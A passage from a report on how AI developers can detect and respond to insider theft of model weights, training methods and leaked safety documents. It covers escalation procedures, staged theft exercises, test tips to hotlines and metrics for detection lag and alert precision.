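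Outside channels can reveal thefts that internal monitoring missed. If a customer, a rival or an agency finds a working copy of the model, the developer learns that its controls failed and can look for how the copy got out before the next model is ready. A developer that relied on egress metering alone would interpret years without an alert as success, whether or not anything had been stolen. A reporting address and occasional fingerprint tests on suspicious services are therefore worth paying for, even though they will almost always reveal a theft too late to protect that model.

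### Algorithmic secrets

An insider can copy a training method in a second, or memorise it, so developers can rarely detect the theft before it is complete. A more realistic aim is to detect it before the recipient has built something with the method. That allows days or months instead of minutes, which makes slower channels much more useful. Colleagues can notice someone reading material unrelated to their job, recruiters may hear odd things from applicants, and a review at resignation can find what the monitoring software missed.

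Moore and colleagues, who proposed the review at resignation, assume that most of the harm comes after the insider leaves. That is reasonable for an engineer who takes design notes to a new job, because the old employer can still demand the documents back or warn the new employer. The assumption fails if a thief has already sent a set of weights abroad, in which case the review can only help with recovery.

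The review needs some preparation. In their version, employees agree when they are hired that the company owns the information and may review their activity, which strengthens the company's position in court. The personnel department also keeps a list of everyone with access to valuable information, so it knows whose departure to report. In the Carnegie Mellon database, scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople were especially likely to steal. This hardly narrows the search at an AI developer, so it would be better to rank departing employees by the secrets they could read.

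Moore and colleagues suspect that the review works less well for dismissals than for resignations. Someone who expects to be dismissed may copy material early, and someone who doesn't may copy it in the hour after hearing the news. The company should therefore review the logs before the dismissal meeting and suspend access during it.

All of the thefts in the study left technical traces, which is encouraging for a company that keeps its logs. But the study used cases with a precise date for the last theft, and a theft without a technical trace would rarely have such a date. If a researcher leaves with a method memorized, the company has no record of the theft to review. It may learn of the loss only when a rival's product or paper closely resembles its own work, and even then the rival may have had the same idea independently.

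### Safety-relevant leaks

When someone gives safety-relevant information to the press, the company first learns of it from the article, and spending more on detection gains it a few days at most. The exceptions are leaks that never become public, such as a security design passed to a foreign agency. A developer should protect that kind of document as it would an algorithmic secret.

After a public leak, the company should make repairs first, since it can do so without knowing who the source was. It can then decide whether to trace the source. An article that embarrasses the company but doesn't help attackers may not justify a search that makes researchers afraid to talk to evaluators.

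Tracing a leaked document should begin with the company's own records of who opened it, but access alone proves little. If 60 people opened the document and one of them was the source, each has less than a 2% chance of being that person on this evidence. The source may also be someone who heard about the document without opening it. The company therefore needs a stronger reason to search a person's messages than their presence on the list.

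Before anyone lists suspects, a lawyer who doesn't report to the head of security should consider whether the disclosure may be protected. Protection depends on what the disclosure concerned and who received it, and a document that an employee lawfully gave to a regulator can later reach a newspaper. If the lawyer can't tell, the inquiry can continue with the company's records but leave personal devices alone. American companies have a further reason for care because the US Department of Justice revised the guidance its prosecutors use to judge compliance programmes in September 2024, and the revision emphasises whistleblower protection, among other subjects, according to Hull, Goertz and colleagues (2024) in *DOJ Updates the Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Program Memorandum, Emphasizing Emerging Technologies*.

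### From first signal to containment

Signals from every channel should enter the same procedure. Otherwise, three different offices will handle an alert, a colleague's remark and a supplier's email, and nobody will notice that all three concern the same engineer. The table shows one possible procedure. The time limits are suggestions, and a small company would combine some of the roles.

| Step | Time limit | Who decides | Evidence to preserve |
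|---|---|---|---|
| Record the signal | At once | Security officer on duty | The original alert or message and its time of arrival; the reporter's name in a separate file |
| Stop any transfer in progress | Minutes | On-call engineer, without asking permission | Record of the connection and the amount of data that left |
| Suspend routine deletion | 1 hour | Security officer on duty | Access logs, badge records, camera footage and backups, as far back as they go |
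| Check for a protected disclosure | Same day | Lawyer outside the security team | The lawyer's advice, with any protected material sealed off |
| Test the signal | 3 days | Lead investigator | Notes of every search, including those that found nothing |
| Decide what to do about the person | 1 day | Head of security, a lawyer, the personnel department and the owner of the information | The options considered and the reasons for the choice |
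| Contain | Minutes, everywhere at once | The same group | Full copies of the person's devices before anyone else uses them |
| Close or refer the case | 2 weeks | A second investigator who did not work on it | The complete file, marked as proven, disproven or unresolved |

The on-call engineer can act alone because stopping a transfer costs little and is easy to reverse. Suppose, with invented figures, that interrupting a legitimate transfer costs $50,000 in delays and losing the weights would cost $500 million. Stopping the transfer is then worthwhile whenever the chance of theft exceeds one in 10,000, and almost any unexplained transfer of weights will be at least that likely to be theft. Wrongly suspending a person harms somebody innocent and discourages colleagues from reporting. In the table, that decision therefore belongs to a group that includes the owner of the information, who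 can judge whether the material was sensitive and whether the person had a reason to have it.

Checking whether a leak is a protected disclosure must never delay the engineer responding to it. If somebody is sending out an entire set of weights, the company can stop the transfer before asking about the motive.

When testing the signal, the investigator should look for earlier signals about the same person. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, nobody investigated them adequately or told other departments about them. ADT later found that more than seven calls over two years had concerned one theft scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought a proper inquiry after the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

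The investigator must also search beyond the event that raised the alarm, across other accounts and routes and as far back as the logs go. Google did not do this with Ding in December 2023. A company should not ask the person for an explanation until this search is finished, because asking would warn a thief, and an innocent person can answer just as well three days later.

Anonymous reports need some protection from the people who rank them. *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (University of New Hampshire, 2010) describes research on audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. Committee members found anonymous allegations less credible and often chose not to investigate them, but devoted substantial resources to an identical allegation from a named person. The difference was greatest when the allegation threatened the directors'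 own reputations. A developer could remove the sender's details from reports before anyone ranks them, and let the investigator ask for those details later. A report that implicates a senior executive or the head of security should go to outside counsel instead of the group in the table.

A developer has to cut off all of a suspect's access at once, because closing one account warns a thief who can still delete files through another. A single prepared instruction could close the person's accounts, cancel their keys and badge, lock their devices and end their remote sessions. The developer should test it on a volunteer, because the list of accounts will be incomplete.

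### Planted thefts

A developer can also test its channels by staging thefts from itself. Moore and colleagues note that their review at resignation is hard to test inside real organisations, partly because insider attacks are rare. Staged thefts solve that problem, and because the developer knows how many it staged, it can calculate a detection rate without capture–recapture.

The cheapest way to test detection software is to add invented records to real logs. In *Detecting insider threats in a real corporate database of computer usage activity*, a team led by CERT built scenarios from known insider attacks and added them to the records of about 5,500 employees, choosing people whose normal work resembled the culprit's. The researchers running the software learned which activity was planted only after submitting their results. The planted activity involved 11 people, about 0.2% of the employees,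 and appeared in 0.08% of all person-days.

In the best results, the area under the ROC curve reached 0.979, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking. But most of the person-days ranked as most suspicious were innocent. Planted person-days made up 0.08% of the data and were 65 times as common among the top 50. That is about 5%, or two or three of the 50, so an analyst would have had to examine some 47 innocent days to find them. This was in 2013, and current software may do better. The later *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* reports that the same project's software found a large variety of planted scenarios in 16 months of real data, with no information about what had been planted or when.

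Invented log entries test only the software. To test the analysts and the procedure as well, someone has to stage a theft. A trusted employee might try to move a dummy file of random numbers that matches the weights in size and format and is listed in the company's register as a real model. Others could try a personal cloud account, a portable drive, a photograph of a screen or a colleague's borrowed login. An exercise that used only one route would not show how well the company guards the others.

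Such exercises need firm rules:

- A senior executive and a lawyer authorise each test in writing, and the tester carries a copy.
- No more than three people know the date, and none of them handles alerts.
- The tester never takes real secrets and never makes a real colleague look guilty.
- One of the people who know can stop the test at any moment, and must do so before anyone calls the police or suspends an innocent person.
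- Analysts hear the results soon afterwards, and nobody loses pay or standing over a miss.

The company can also have the tester ask coworkers for documents outside the tester's job, to see whether anyone reports it. It should do this rarely, because people who were kind to a new colleague will dislike learning that they were being tested. Punishing them for not reporting the request would make future reports less likely.

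Even a large testing programme gives only rough figures. If the company detects 12 of 30 planted thefts, its true detection rate for thefts of that kind lies between about 23% and 59%, at 95% confidence. Depending on whom the company chooses as testers, they also know its routes and habits less well than a real insider of ten years, or know its monitoring better. A developer should record which channel detected each theft and whether the others picked up any sign of it, to show whether the channels miss the same cases.

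### Test tips

A test tip is a harmless message sent to check whether a report reaches somebody who can act. Soltes sent nearly 250 companies four inquiries each, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination, asking how to respond. At a fifth of the companies he met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected telephone line, an email that bounced or a link to the wrong website. ProMarket mentions one "anonymous" hotline in his study that accepted email only from company email accounts, which identify the sender.

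Once a message got through, most companies answered. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that about 10% did not respond in time. Soltes concludes that the common complaint that companies ignore their hotlines is exaggerated. But his results can't show whether the companies would have investigated properly, and he points out that a working hotline can pass reports to an investigation team that doesn't work, as happened at ADT.

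An AI developer could send test tips to its web form and security address, and also to a recruiter, the purchasing office, customer support and a few managers. One might come from a supposed supplier who has received a suspicious order for servers, and another from a stranger who says somebody has offered him a model. Some should arrive on a Saturday night. The tips should name only an invented employee, with an account set up for the test, so that no real person ends up with a suspicion on file. The executive who authorised the test can reveal it once an investigator has received the message and preserved the right logs.

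### What to measure

A board would learn most of what it needs to know from four figures. The most obvious is detection lag, but a company that calculates it only from detected cases will make its detection look faster than it is. If 12 of 20 planted thefts are detected, the median lag for those 12 lies between the sixth and seventh shortest lags. The median for all 20 lies between the tenth and eleventh, which may be weeks longer. If fewer than half are detected, the median for the full set cannot be calculated. Real cases belong in a separate figure because nobody knows how many went undetected.

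To measure the share of thefts caught before loss, a developer needs a different cut-off for each kind of material. For weights, it could count a theft as caught if less than a tenth of the file had left, in line with RAND's warning about compressed copies. For algorithmic secrets, it could count a theft discovered before the insider left the company. A combined figure would be meaningless, since the developer could raise it by planting more thefts of the kind it catches easily.

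With only one or two real thefts a year, alert precision (the share of alerts that flag a real theft) will be close to zero if reported honestly, so the company should also report the share of alerts that revealed a real policy breach. Both figures must exclude planted thefts. A team can improve its precision by raising the alert threshold until it receives hardly any alerts, so the board also needs the detection rate.

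The time to answer a tip runs from when a message arrives anywhere in the company until someone with authority to preserve evidence has read it. An automatic acknowledgement doesn't count. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* provides a precedent, recording how often managers at US public companies opened reports, how long they took to complete their reviews and what came of them. The slowest tenth of answers is more revealing than the average, because a message that sits in a recruiter's inbox for a month could be the only warning of a theft.

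Companies have a legal incentive to collect such figures. According to KPMG's *Corporate Compliance* (2024), the Justice Department's revised guidance covers whether compliance staff can get the data they need to monitor and test controls, and how their resources and technology compare with those elsewhere in the company. An AI developer would do poorly on that comparison if its security team searched logs with old software while its researchers used the best available models.
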